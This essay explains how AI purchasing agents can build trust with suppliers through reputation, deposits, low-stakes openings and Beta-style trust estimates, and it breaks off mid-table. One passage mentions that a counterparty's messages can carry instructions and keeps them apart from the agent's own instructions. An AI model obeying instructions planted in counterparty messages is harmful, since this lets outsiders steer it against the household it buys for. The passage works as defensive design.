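Hu and colleagues accept that punishing the operator works today, when most agents have an identifiable one. They expect this to change in two stages. First, agents will delegate to other agents, and the person at the end of the chain will be blamed for things they barely understood or controlled. Later, some agents will have no operator, such as abandoned agents that are still running or agents that pay their own costs from a blockchain wallet.

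That may well happen, but a household does not have to buy vegetables from an abandoned agent. It can deal only with identifiable, liable counterparties and require the supplier to answer for any agent the supplier hires. An argument from Hu and colleagues also supports this. Critics point out that corporations have reputations without having bodies, and Hu and colleagues reply that a corporation's reputation rests on shareholders, executives and employees who suffer when it fails. The reputation of a corporation's agent can rest on the same people.

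They answer several other objections more convincingly. They say marketplace reviews work because manufacturers are liable for defects and their products don't silently change. Safer models would make personas steadier, but safety is a property of one configuration, and the operator can still replace that configuration. Models that keep learning might remember their punishments, but their behaviour would also keep shifting. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person or reset one to last week. They reply to the charge that the comparison trivialises a psychiatric disorder by saying that they are comparing problems of accountability, not anyone's suffering.

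The argument is therefore strong against ratings that follow an agent's name, but much weaker against a record of a firm that would lose money by cheating. The firm must still be expensive for its owner to replace. If the owner can register another company next week, the household gains little from knowing the first one's name.

### What free identities cost honest newcomers

Changing identity to escape a bad record is called *whitewashing*. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled its consequences in a large population. Each round, players play a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly assigned partner. Everyone can look up what each name has done, and anyone can take a new name for free. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them.

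If names were permanent, everyone could cooperate by default and defect only against someone who had misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because serial defectors can return as trusted newcomers. One way to stop them is a market-wide grim trigger, in which everyone defects permanently after a single violation. But in a large population, someone will soon defect by mistake and end all cooperation.

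A sturdier arrangement is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established players sometimes defect against them. This makes an old name worth keeping, because anyone who abandons it is treated as a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than this when names are free, the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable in such a market.

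The cost falls on honest newcomers as well, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If α is the share of players who leave each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 under full cooperation to

1 − α / (2 − α)

When α is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average and lose about 5%. When α is 0.25, they stay for four rounds on average and lose about 14%. Operators who often replace their agents under new names can therefore expect to lose more than those who keep one name for years.

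Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick describe online playing-card swaps in which a trader without a reputation had to mail a card first and hope that the established trader would reciprocate. A new greengrocer might have to deliver before the household pays. Another form is an opening phase of small orders, and the next section covers how to set it.

### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

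Suppose a broker's agent holds customers' payments until their boxes arrive. Its operator earns 5 points a round, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent runs off with the money, the operator has to start again under a new name and earns nothing for ten rounds, counting the round of the theft. The theft then costs it

5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 32.6 points

The operator gains by stealing 40 points but not by stealing 30. If it has to put down a 10-point deposit that it forfeits by stealing, a theft of 40 leaves it with 30. That is less than the 32.6 it also loses, so the deposit deters the theft.

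How much the operator loses by stealing depends heavily on how long it takes to win back its customers. If it could do so in three rounds, for instance with fake ratings, it would lose only 13.6 points. Even permanent exclusion would lose it just 50, so without a deposit nothing in this market deters a theft of 60. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good record within hours by completing many small, honest deals at machine speed, then exploit that record in one large deal.

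Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, turn this comparison into a general model. They describe a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The *level* is how well customers rate the agent, and the *maturity* is how much evidence supports the rating. These determine how much business customers entrust to the agent each round. In their simulations, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with a perfect rating gets a volume of 0.2 at a maturity of 0.04, and 0.9 at a maturity of 0.81.

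Each round, the agent chooses between honest work and what Gatta and colleagues call a one-shot deviation. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it deviates, it takes a share of the volume, pays a cost to start again, and continues with a poor reputation or a new name. It picks whichever option is worth more to it over all future rounds.

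A better reputation raises both sides of this comparison, because the agent has more future fees to lose but also more of other people's money within reach. Let f be the fee and θ the share it can steal, both as fractions of the volume, with δ as before. With no deposit, and a reputation that changes only slightly with each deal, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation when

θ > f / (1 − δ)

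The right-hand side is the value of the fee over all future rounds. Gatta and colleagues' simulations use a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70%. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that handles $100 a round can steal $70, while its honest fees are worth $60. If starting again under a new identity costs a fixed $50, and we ignore what that identity would earn, the agent stays honest because stealing $70 would cost it $110 in lost fees and restart costs. An agent that handles $1,000 a round would steal under the same assumptions, because it would gain $700 at a cost of $650.

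At a discount factor of 0.95, the same fees are worth $120 for every $100 handled, and a better reputation makes agents of any size more reliable. A designer can therefore use the condition to judge whether growth makes cheating more or less tempting, but not to predict whether a particular agent will cheat. The condition also becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

A deposit proportional to the volume reduces what a thief can keep. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, if tying up money costs 3% of the deposit each round, temptation stops rising with reputation once the deposit exceeds about 14% of the volume. Deposits work less well when tying up money costs more. In the broker example, if holding the deposit costs 5% a round, honest work becomes less profitable, so the 10-point deposit no longer deters the theft of 40. The operator would have to put down about 11 points.

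Gatta and colleagues show that larger deposits also lead honest agents to spend less on quality. Each extra order locks up more money and is therefore less profitable, so the good rating that attracts such orders is worth less effort. A deposit might stop the supplier from vanishing with the household's money but also lead to slightly worse tomatoes. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the deposit no higher than needed to deter theft.

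In the model, cheating is more attractive if an agent can steal and keep part of its reputation under the same name than if it has to start from nothing. A marketplace that catches an agent stealing should therefore cancel the agent's record, since a few bad ratings on top of a thousand good ones may hardly hurt it. These findings are theoretical, and the model assumes that ratings reflect quality exactly, which real ratings do not.

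### What to ask of a counterparty

The most useful safeguard is to bind the agent to a legal person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking someone's identity and linking it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. An intermediary can keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed, for example in a lawsuit. The intermediary's files may still leak, and whistleblowers have good reasons to stay anonymous. People without accepted documents may be unable to take part.

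Chan and colleagues also describe *agent IDs* and *certificates*. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. Certificates attached to the ID contain claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work. An ID can help attackers find a valuable target, and a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research on a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with the company's seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

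Someone who wants to stay private can still commit to one identity. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace. In their analogy, the applicant seals a letter containing the new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, then signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope unopened, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The intermediary then knows that the person has a pseudonym, but not which one. Software can do the same thing with encryption. If the pseudonym belongs to the operator, all of the operator's agents can share it, and deleting one of them no longer erases the record.

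To address the problem that Kang and colleagues found, the supplier should announce a new model, new instructions or new tools before the first order they affect. The household should then inspect every box for the next four weeks, even if it normally checks one in four. These announcements reveal something about the supplier's technology, though Hu and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that could confirm a configuration without disclosing it. A small firm that rents its agent may not know when the provider updates the model, so it can promise only to pass on any notice it gets. It should remain liable for changes it never heard about.

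A signed history is a cheaper way to check that the counterparty is the same one. Each week both agents sign a short entry with the quantity, grade, price and any complaint. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Fifty signed entries can prove that all of them were signed with the same key, but not that the same supplier signed them, because a supplier can copy a key or sell it along with the business. Fixed fields help keep the entries usable when an agent's model changes. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which records with a fixed structure survived a change of model reliably, while an agent's accuracy with condensed notes in ordinary language shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points. A year of entries also reveals a good deal about what a family eats, so the two sides should agree in advance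 on who else may see them.

Deposits reveal little about the people who pay them, but they exclude people who can't afford them. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this problem using entry fees. Suppose cheating gains a player 1 point and a full stay in the market is worth 10. A dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 to a rich one. The fee has to be at least $100 to deter the rich player, but $100 is worth 100 points to the poor player, who therefore stays away. The effect is milder with a deposit because an honest player gets it back, but the player still needs the money up front. Someone also has to decide when a player forfeits the deposit. For the household and its supplier, that could be the arbiter they named in their first agreement.

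The household probably needs no deposit. It pays $40 when a box leaves the warehouse, so that is the most the supplier can take. If the supplier makes $8 a box and would need ten weeks to replace the customer, stealing the $40 would cost it about $52 in lost profit at a discount factor of 0.9. If the household accepted a discount for paying for 13 boxes in advance, the supplier would hold $520 and the household would need a deposit of about $468 to be safe, so paying weekly is simpler.

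## Start at low stakes and raise them

Starting with small orders limits what the household can lose to a new supplier in the first few weeks. This also makes it expensive for a supplier to keep starting again with new customers, and the size of that expense determines how large later orders can safely be.

### A plan with restarts

To deter serial defectors, who cheat one partner and move on to the next, Berker and Conitzer have everyone follow the same planned sequence of actions. If either player departs from the plan, the two separate and each restarts it with a new partner. The plan is an *equilibrium with restarts* if no player can ever gain by departing from it.

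Their example is a game with three actions: defection (D), modest cooperation (C₁) and full cooperation (C₂). The row player's points come first:

| | D | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| **C₁** | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **C₂** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

If everyone plays C₂ from the start, a serial defector earns 14 a round and an honest player 8. Suppose instead that the plan is to play D in the first round, C₁ in the second, and C₂ in every later round. Two players who follow it each earn 4, then 5, then 8 a round (the *goal payoff*) for as long as they stay together. A player who has to start again earns 4 and 5 instead of 8 and 8, a loss of 4 + 3 = 7 points. Cheating on a partner who plays C₂ earns 14, which is 6 more than the goal payoff, so a player who cheats and then has to start again ends up 1 point worse off.

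The same test applies to every step of a plan. For very patient players, the total sacrificed in earlier rounds must exceed what a deviation now would gain over the goal payoff. If g is the goal payoff, pᵢ the planned payoff in round i, and dₖ the most a player can get by deviating in round k, then for every k

(g − p₁) + (g − p₂) + … + (g − pₖ₋₁) > dₖ − g

The plan D, C₁, C₂, C₂, … passes at each step:

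| Round | Planned payoff | Best deviation | Sacrificed so far | Deviation's gain over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (D)** | 4 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| **2 (C₁)** | 5 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| **3 and later (C₂)** | 8 | 14 | 7 | 6 |

The plan D, C₂, C₂, … fails in round 2, when players have given up only 4 points and can gain 6 by cheating. Someone who always cheats in the second round and then leaves alternates between earning 4 and 14 points, an average of 9 per round. The plan C₁, C₂, C₂, … fails in round 1, because a player can take 11 points from a new partner every round. Extra rounds of C₁ before the first C₂ don't reduce stability, but they delay the 8 points for no benefit.

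Berker and Conitzer call the low-payoff rounds a "hazing period". After a deviation, two partners can return to the first round together instead of separating. The deviator then loses as much as it would by starting again with a stranger.

### Two opening rounds in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players defect in each opening round and get 1, which is 2 points less than the goal payoff of 3. Cheating on a cooperative partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. One opening round is therefore not enough to deter cheating, because the loss only equals the gain and comes later. Two opening rounds are enough, because the loss is then 4 points.

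The second opening round also makes a difference at a discount factor of 0.9. With only one opening round, an honest player earns a total of 28 points, while a player who cheats in every second round earns 28.9. With two, an honest player earns 26.2 points and a player who cheats in every third round earns 22.0. The second opening round lowers an honest player's total by 1.8 points, but without it players would earn more by cheating.

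*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives a formula for any prisoner's dilemma with patient players. It divides the gain from cheating on a cooperative partner by the loss in each opening round, rounds the result down, and adds one. Here that gives 2 / 2 + 1 = 2.

Less patient players need a longer opening. With two opening rounds, cooperation requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a discount factor of at least 0.618. A third round lowers the minimum to about 0.544. The minimum never falls below 0.5, the grim-trigger threshold from the first section, because even an endless opening would punish a cheat exactly as grim trigger does.

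### The cheapest opening, and unequal partners

A designer can find the shortest opening by simple division when there are only two actions, but has to search when there are many, such as different order sizes combined with different payment terms. Berker and Conitzer prove that the best plan always settles on one payoff and repeats it forever, and that if the players are patient enough, this is the highest payoff two players can get by playing the same action.

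Finding the opening with the smallest total sacrifice is *weakly NP-hard*, which means that no known method stays fast in every case once the payoffs are very large numbers. In practice, it is quick. Whether players will keep to a step depends only on how much they have sacrificed so far, so a program can work out, for each possible total, how to continue with the least further sacrifice. Berker and Conitzer also give a method that finds an opening whose total sacrifice is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

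In the opening that sacrifices the fewest points, payoffs sometimes fall from one round to the next. In one of their examples, the opening has to sacrifice more than 10 points in total. One action sacrifices 5 and is safe from the start, while another sacrifices 6 but is safe only after players have given up more than 4. Playing the first action and then the second sacrifices 11 points, but the payoff falls in the second round. An opening whose payoffs never fall would have to use the first action three times, sacrificing 15 points.

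These results assume that both players have the same options and payoffs. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) drop that assumption in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, so each player has to pass the test separately. The opening with the smallest combined sacrifice may then be unfair. In one of their games, it gives one player 5 points and the other 50, though both eventually get 99 a round. Taking turns can also work better than equal treatment in every round. In another game, players get 8 each if both cooperate but average 8.5 if they alternate between 17 and 0.

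Fleischmann and colleagues also let players leave without cheating first. Suppose two players must agree on who gets a single point, and both lose 100 if they fail to agree. Whoever gets the point in the first round of the plan can leave and do the same with the next partner. A supplier that gives every new customer a free box has the same problem, since a household's agent can take the box and switch to another supplier. An introductory offer should therefore give its reward only after several orders.

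Fleischmann and colleagues show that patient players can sustain a goal if there is some first step at which neither player could get more by cheating than its average payoff under the goal. Some goals have no such first step, and no opening, however long, can make them sustainable. For a purchasing agent, this makes the terms of the first order especially important.

### Do populations learn such plans?

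A plan with restarts works if everyone already follows it. Russell and colleagues ask what happens when players start with different plans and gradually copy those who do better. In their model, each player goes through a fixed list of moves, then repeats the last one indefinitely. When two players' moves differ, their interaction restarts.

With lists of three moves, the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, a population ends up with either everyone always defecting or everyone defecting twice and then cooperating. It reaches cooperation if it starts with more than about 70 players who follow the cooperative plan for every 100 who always defect, regardless of what the rest do. As the lists grow longer and players become very patient, the share of starting populations that end in permanent defection shrinks towards zero.

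Longer lists also allow longer openings, and populations tend to adopt them. With seven moves there are 128 possible plans, and 17 of them are stable. One is permanent defection, and the other 16 start with two defections and end in cooperation. Russell and colleagues simulated 100,000 starting populations and found that the plans that attracted the most populations had longer openings than necessary.

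A more cautious player exploits a less cautious one. Suppose a player who cooperates from the third round meets one who waits until the fourth. Each gets 1 point in each of the first two rounds. In the third, the player who cooperates gets 0 and the other gets 5, and then they start again. Over each three-round cycle, the more cautious player averages 2.3 points per round and the other 0.7. Two players who both cooperate from the third round would do better than either of these players, but they rarely meet while players are using many different plans.

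Longer openings lose players more points when restarts happen by accident. If one round in ten ends with a restart although nobody cheated, very patient players average 2.62 points with two opening rounds and 2.18 with five, according to Russell and colleagues' formula. If accidents happen in at least half of all rounds, no cooperative plan in this game is stable.

Russell and colleagues assume an infinite population that mixes at random, and they did not test language models. Still, their finding gives a marketplace a good reason to publish a standard opening, because agents that all know its length from the start are less likely to drift into an unnecessarily long one.

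### What economists had already found

Economists studied gradual beginnings well before computer scientists looked for the one that gives up the least payoff. Datta's *Building Trust* (1996) models borrowers who can run off with a lender's money. Trust grows slowly in the arrangement that is best for lenders, even though there is no uncertainty about what kind of person each borrower is. Kranton's *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (1996) describes the lower payoff at the beginning as a "bond" and shows that simple plans that start this way achieve as much cooperation as possible when people can always find new partners.

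Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, added people who care only about the present. Relationships in their model begin with a test and move to cooperation if both sides pass. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, let partners who are unsure of each other choose the stakes together. He found that starting small is the only outcome that survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to change their plan.

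*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which partners can leave. If everyone follows the same strategy, relationships have to begin with a period of trust-building. A population with a mix of strategies can include people who cooperate earlier, and can do better as a result. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* adds letters that partners can write for each other once they have begun to cooperate. Nobody can check the letters' contents, but their existence still shortens the trust-building period.

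Real traders behave in similar ways. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) cites a study of lenders in a Pakistani district who gave new clients small "testing loans". It also cites research on Kenyan rose exporters, who cut promised deliveries when political violence disrupted supply, but cut them less for long-standing customers. This fits the theory that an established relationship is worth protecting, although long-standing customers may differ from new ones in other ways.

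### Why two partners might skip the opening

The household and its new supplier could agree to skip the small orders. As long as everyone else still insists on them, the prospect of starting small again with someone else would keep both sides honest. The pair would benefit from other people's caution without having to start small themselves. But every other pair can make the same agreement. If they all do, a cheater loses nothing by starting again, and it becomes worthwhile to cheat one partner after another. Kranton noticed this problem, and Ghosh and Ray (2023) treat it as the central difficulty.

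One reply is that partners who are unsure of each other have their own reason to start small. Suppose a box sells for $40, costs the supplier $32, and is worth $48 to the household, so each side gains $8 from an honest sale. The household pays $24 when the box leaves the warehouse and $16 after inspecting it. If the supplier takes the first payment and sends nothing, the household loses $24. The household can therefore expect to gain from a full-size first order only if more than three quarters of new suppliers are honest. If fewer are, it expects to lose money, and it would lose less on a small order that showed equally well whether the supplier is honest.

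Uncertainty about strangers also makes starting again with a new partner less attractive to a patient cheat, since that partner may cheat too. In the prisoner's dilemma, if half of all strangers defect, a serial defector averages 3 points a round, the same as an honest player in a steady relationship. If more than half defect, patient players have a reason to stay honest even without a deliberate low-stakes opening.

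Ghosh and Ray prove that when enough people are short-sighted, two partners who do what is best for themselves also follow the plan that is best for the market. When too many people are patient and reliable, no such plan exists, and the market needs a longer low-stakes opening than any two partners would choose. The reply from uncertainty is therefore weakest in a market where most agents are honest, which is the kind its operator would be trying to build.

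Another reply is to make both sides give up something they cannot get back. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argue that a custom of exchanging gifts at the start can lead to trust even if the gifts are useless. It helps if they are useless, because if each gift were worth its full price to the recipient, two people who exchanged gifts would end up where they started, and a cheat could keep repeating the exchange with new partners at no loss.

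Ghosh and Ray object that two partners have as much reason to drop the gifts as to drop the small orders. That is true if the partners can discuss it beforehand, but dropping the gifts is much harder if the money is already spent when they first speak. A marketplace could charge both sides a fee for each introduction, so their agents would have nothing left to waive when they begin to bargain. The two sides might avoid the fee by meeting elsewhere, so it works best where the marketplace offers something else they need, such as identity checks.

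A household can write into its agent's mandate that the agent may not skip the low-stakes opening. If it tells the supplier about this rule, the supplier's agent gains nothing by arguing against it. But the household has to want the rule, and in a trustworthy market it might prefer to skip the opening and rely on other people to go through it. A marketplace can avoid depending on each household's restraint by setting the same opening for everyone.

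### An opening for the purchasing agent

Suppose the household moves to another town and finds a supplier through a marketplace where either side can replace the other within a week. The household wants to work up to a $40 box. The costs and values are the same as in the previous example and shrink in proportion for smaller boxes, so each side gains $2 from a $10 box.

The household's agent should first work out how much each side could gain by cheating. The household pays 60% of the price on dispatch and 40% after inspection. If a supplier takes the 60% on a $10 box and sends nothing, it gains $6. If the household keeps the box, which is worth $12 to it, and refuses to pay the rest, it also gains $6. Both amounts are below the $8 that an honest full-size sale brings each side, so the first order passes the test. It would fail if the household paid the whole $10 in advance, because a supplier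 could make more by taking $10 from a different household every week than by selling honestly.

At full size, each side could take $24, which is $16 more than the goal payoff of $8. The opening therefore has to sacrifice more than $16 on each side. A week with a $10 box sacrifices $6, so three such weeks give $18. That is enough for very patient partners but not at a discount factor of 0.9, where cheating on the first $40 box would be worth $81.40 and honesty $80. One week with a $20 box adds $4 to the sacrifice and reduces the value of cheating to $78.70. This leads to the following schedule:

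| Week | Box | Payment | Access for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 3** | $10 | $6 on dispatch, $4 after inspection | Address, delivery times and the child's celery allergy |
| **4** | $20 | $12 on dispatch, $8 after inspection | The family's likes and dislikes as well |
| **5 onwards** | $40 | $24 on dispatch, $16 after inspection | Orders up to four weeks ahead as well |

The agent moves to the next row only when someone has opened and approved every box so far. Checking one box in four is not enough at this stage, and even agents that trade every hour should wait for the inspections.

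If the household paid the full $40 on dispatch, the supplier's gain over the goal payoff would double to $32, and the opening would have to be much longer. Full prepayment was reasonably safe with the household's previous supplier because it would have needed ten weeks to replace a customer, but the new supplier can replace one immediately.

Data needs a stricter rule than money, because the household can reduce next week's payment but cannot take back an address. The supplier needs to know about the allergy from the first box, since a mistake could hurt the child. It never needs the family's holiday dates, because the agent can skip that week's order. If a dishonest supplier could sell those dates for $10, its gain from cheating at full size would rise from $16 to $26, more than the $22 given up in the opening.

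Suppose that in week 2 the supplier's agent writes that both sides are clearly serious and offers a small discount if the household moves to full boxes straight away, with full payment on dispatch. The supplier has sacrificed $6 so far, and full prepayment would let it gain more than $30 over its usual profit by sending nothing. The household's agent declines and offers to order a $20 box on the usual terms instead. That would let the supplier gain $12 − $8 = $4, less than the $6 it has sacrificed, although the household's agent would then have to order another small box before the first $40 order to make up the lost sacrifice. If the supplier insists on prepayment, the household's agent refers the offer to the household.

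These calculations probably overstate how long the opening needs to be for a supplier with spare capacity. The models give each player one partner at a time, so a new partner replaces the old one. A supplier with spare capacity could keep both customers, so if it cheats, it loses all of the old customer's future business, which is a much bigger loss than a few weeks of small orders.

### When to change the length

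One household sees too few new suppliers to learn much from its own openings, but the company that provides the purchasing agent can compare thousands. The clearest sign that an opening is too short is a cluster of violations around the first full-size order. If suppliers deliver four good boxes and then a suspicious number fail on the fifth, dishonest ones are filling the small orders properly just to reach the large one. The company should then add a small order or reduce the share that households pay on dispatch. It should also recalculate before any unusually large order, such as the wedding catering in the first section.

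If the opening is too long, some good suppliers will refuse the terms and others will leave before the orders grow, even though neither side has a complaint. The company can test for this by giving a randomly chosen group of households a shorter opening. If violations are as rare in that group and more suppliers stay, the shorter opening is better.

A few cheats in the first week don't justify a longer opening. Berker and Conitzer suggest it may be better to tolerate a small number of people who always cheat and leave than to burden everyone else. If one new supplier in 50 takes the $6 and disappears, the average household loses 12 cents. An extra week of small boxes costs each household and each honest supplier $6.

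## Keep a record and judge whether a violation occurred

The household's orders grow only while someone approves every box, so its agent needs a clear standard for approval and a reliable record of past boxes. Suppose the new supplier has delivered five good boxes: three at $10, one at $20 and one at $40. In week 6, the second $40 box contains second-grade tomatoes, although the supplier's agent had confirmed first-grade ones. The household's agent must decide whether someone mislabelled a crate or the supplier has started to cheat, and most of its evidence is what it recorded before the bad box arrived.

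### What to log

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), who developed a trust model for software agents called TRAVOS, count an interaction as good if it fulfils the agents' expectations, for example those they recorded in a contract. The agent therefore has to write down the expectation before the delivery. Its entry for week 6 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Agreed terms** | One $40 box with first-grade tomatoes, by noon on Tuesday. Both agents signed on Monday |
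| **Delivered** | Box at 11:30. Second-grade tomatoes. Two more courgettes than ordered |
| **Evidence** | Photo of the crate label and the tomatoes at 11:50. Courier's seal intact |
| **Counterparty's version** | "Wrong label on a crate at the warehouse." The supplier's agent wrote this at 10:15, before the household complained |
| **Who it acted for** | The supplier's registered company. No change of model announced since week 1 |
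| **Money at risk** | $24, paid on dispatch |
| **Own conduct** | Order sent on time, first payment made, no change requested |
| **Verdict** | Violation, probably an error. Open to revision |

The two agents can share and sign a record of the facts, but the household should keep private its judgment of whether a violation occurred. If the supplier knew how the household judges violations, it would know how much it could get away with.

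The agent should not count boxes that nobody opened as good. If the household checks one box in four, 50 deliveries without a complaint amount to about 12 observations. The agent should also log errors in the household's favour, such as the extra courgettes. Nobody complains about these, but they help to distinguish carelessness from cheating.

The log should keep the counterparty's messages word for word and separate from the agent's own conclusions, because a summary by the agent may repeat any misunderstanding that caused the problem. The messages should also be kept out of the memory that holds the agent's instructions, because they can contain instructions that the agent should not follow.

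### From a record to an estimate

*Direct trust* is an estimate of a counterparty's conduct drawn from one's own dealings with it. The standard way to calculate it is the Beta model, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, applied to electronic commerce. The model assumes that the supplier has some fixed but unknown chance of delivering a good box. Before the first delivery, it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each delivery then makes some values more likely and others less so, and the average of the resulting distribution is

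(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The estimate is 0.5 before any dealings. It is 2/3, or 0.67, after one good dealing, and 19/22, or 0.86, after 18 good and 2 bad ones. Without the 1 added to the number of good dealings and the 2 added to the total, one good dealing would give an estimate of 100%.

The agent can check whether this estimate is high enough for the stakes. For a $40 box on the payment terms in the previous section, the household needs a chance above 0.75 that the supplier will deliver. Two good dealings give an estimate of exactly 0.75, so the agent needs a third, which raises it to 0.80. This assumes that a supplier who delivers small boxes will also deliver large ones, but a dishonest supplier can deliver the small ones and then fail to deliver a large one.

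The agent also needs to know how reliable its estimate is. After 18 good dealings and 2 bad ones, the chance that the supplier's true rate of good dealings lies within 0.1 of the estimate is about 86%, compared with about 27% after a single good dealing.

### How quickly to forget

According to ElSalamouny et al. (2009), the Beta model assumes that a party's behaviour never changes. Suppliers do change their staff, prices and models, so most designers make old evidence count for less. The agent multiplies both counts by a *forgetting factor* before it adds each new dealing. With a factor of 0.9, the latest dealing has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so even after a long history the estimate is based on the equivalent of about ten dealings.

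Suppose a supplier delivers 50 good boxes and then 5 bad ones. Without forgetting, its estimate is still 0.89. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.57, a much better warning. But forgetting also caps the estimate at 11/12, or about 0.92, even for a supplier with a perfect record.

Designers apply the forgetting factor in different ways. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, multiplies every term in the formula by the factor, including the 1 and 2. An inactive agent's estimate then stays the same while the evidence behind it loses weight. If the factor applies only to the counts of good and bad dealings, the estimate drifts back towards 0.5. That seems better after a change of model, when the household knows less about what it will get. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) uses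 a smaller forgetting factor for good conduct than for bad, so good conduct fades faster.

How often the factor applies should also depend on how often the agents deal. If it applies once per interaction, ten weekly boxes cover more than two months, but for two agents that deal every hour, yesterday's violations would lose most of their weight by this evening. For them, the factor should apply per day or per week.

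Even with the right clock, forgetting can hide periodic cheating. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate for a supplier that cheats on every twentieth box recovers to 0.90 before it cheats again, only slightly below the 0.92 for a supplier that never cheats. The agent should therefore keep the full log and check it for patterns, even if its estimate gives older records less weight.

### What TRAVOS and FIRE add

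TRAVOS also calculates trust as a probability from past dealings. When an agent has too little experience of a partner, TRAVOS adds reports from others and allows for their possible inaccuracy. The household could use the firmness figure above to decide when to ask for these reports. At 27% it needs outside help, and at 86% it can probably rely on its own log. Hu and colleagues point out that TRAVOS gives all past dealings equal weight, so it depends even more than other models on partners never changing. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes the Personalized Trust Model, which discounts older reports.

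Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, present FIRE, a model that combines several kinds of evidence for systems that agents keep entering and leaving. Huynh's thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, lists four kinds. *Interaction trust* comes from the agent's own dealings, and *role-based trust* comes from relationships between the parties. In the household's case, for example, the supplier's agent and the courier's agent might belong to the same company, which would make one a poor witness for the other. The other two kinds, witness reports and references that the supplier itself provides, belong with reputation.

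The other sources are most useful to a new household, which has no past dealings of its own to judge from. Once it has opened twenty boxes, those sources add little unless something changes.

### Violations that do lasting damage

The Beta model weights good and bad dealings equally, but Pant and Yu (2025) argue in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* that people lose trust much faster than they gain it. They designed their model for organisations that cooperate and compete at once, such as car makers in an alliance. It keeps two numbers between 0 and 1 for each partner: trust (T), which changes with current conduct, and damage (R), which records past violations.

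After each dealing, the agent scores the partner's conduct with a signal s between −1 and 1, depending on how far it was above or below expectations. With Pant and Yu's typical parameters, the rules are:

- **After good conduct:** T rises by 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R)
- **After a violation:** T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5D), where D, from 0 to 1, is how much one side depends on the other
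- **Damage:** R rises by 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R) after a violation, and 3% of any existing damage fades each round

Suppose the household trusts the supplier at 0.80, has no record of damage, and can easily replace the supplier, so D is 0. A violation with s close to −1 lowers trust to 0.56 and raises damage to 0.60. If every later dealing scores close to +1, trust returns to 0.80 after about 15 dealings, compared with about eight without the damage term. If the household had depended heavily on the supplier, with D at 0.8, the violation would have lowered trust to 0.46.

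The signal is zero when a partner does exactly what the other side expects, so a supplier that always delivers exactly what it promised never gains any trust. A designer who copies these rules would have to set the household's baseline below the agreed terms to reward boxes that meet them.

The evidence for the model is thin. Pant and Yu ran 78,125 combinations of parameters and report that trust typically falls three times as fast as it rises. But that figure is the ratio of two parameters they had chosen, so the simulations were almost bound to produce it. In the model's equations, damage slows recovery but does not stop it, although Pant and Yu say that damage puts a ceiling on recovery and keeps trust from returning to its old level. In their simulations, the median setting brought trust to 111% of its earlier level after 35 rounds of cooperation, and more than three quarters of settings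 recovered fully.

Pant and Yu test their model on one real case, the alliance between Renault and Nissan from 1999 to 2025, and give it 49 points out of 60. Nobody had measured trust between the two companies, so they took the periods of cooperation and crisis from published histories, fed them into the model, and gave it points when modeled trust rose in the good periods and fell in the crisis. This confirms that the model behaves as its equations specify, but not that the parameters are right for car makers, let alone for purchasing agents. Keeping a slow memory of violations next to a fast estimate is still useful, since it would catch the supplier that cheats on every twentieth box.

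### Seven explanations for a bad box

An estimate can tell the household how often things go wrong, but it doesn't say why. The second-grade tomatoes in week 6 have at least seven possible explanations:

| Cause | What may have happened | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
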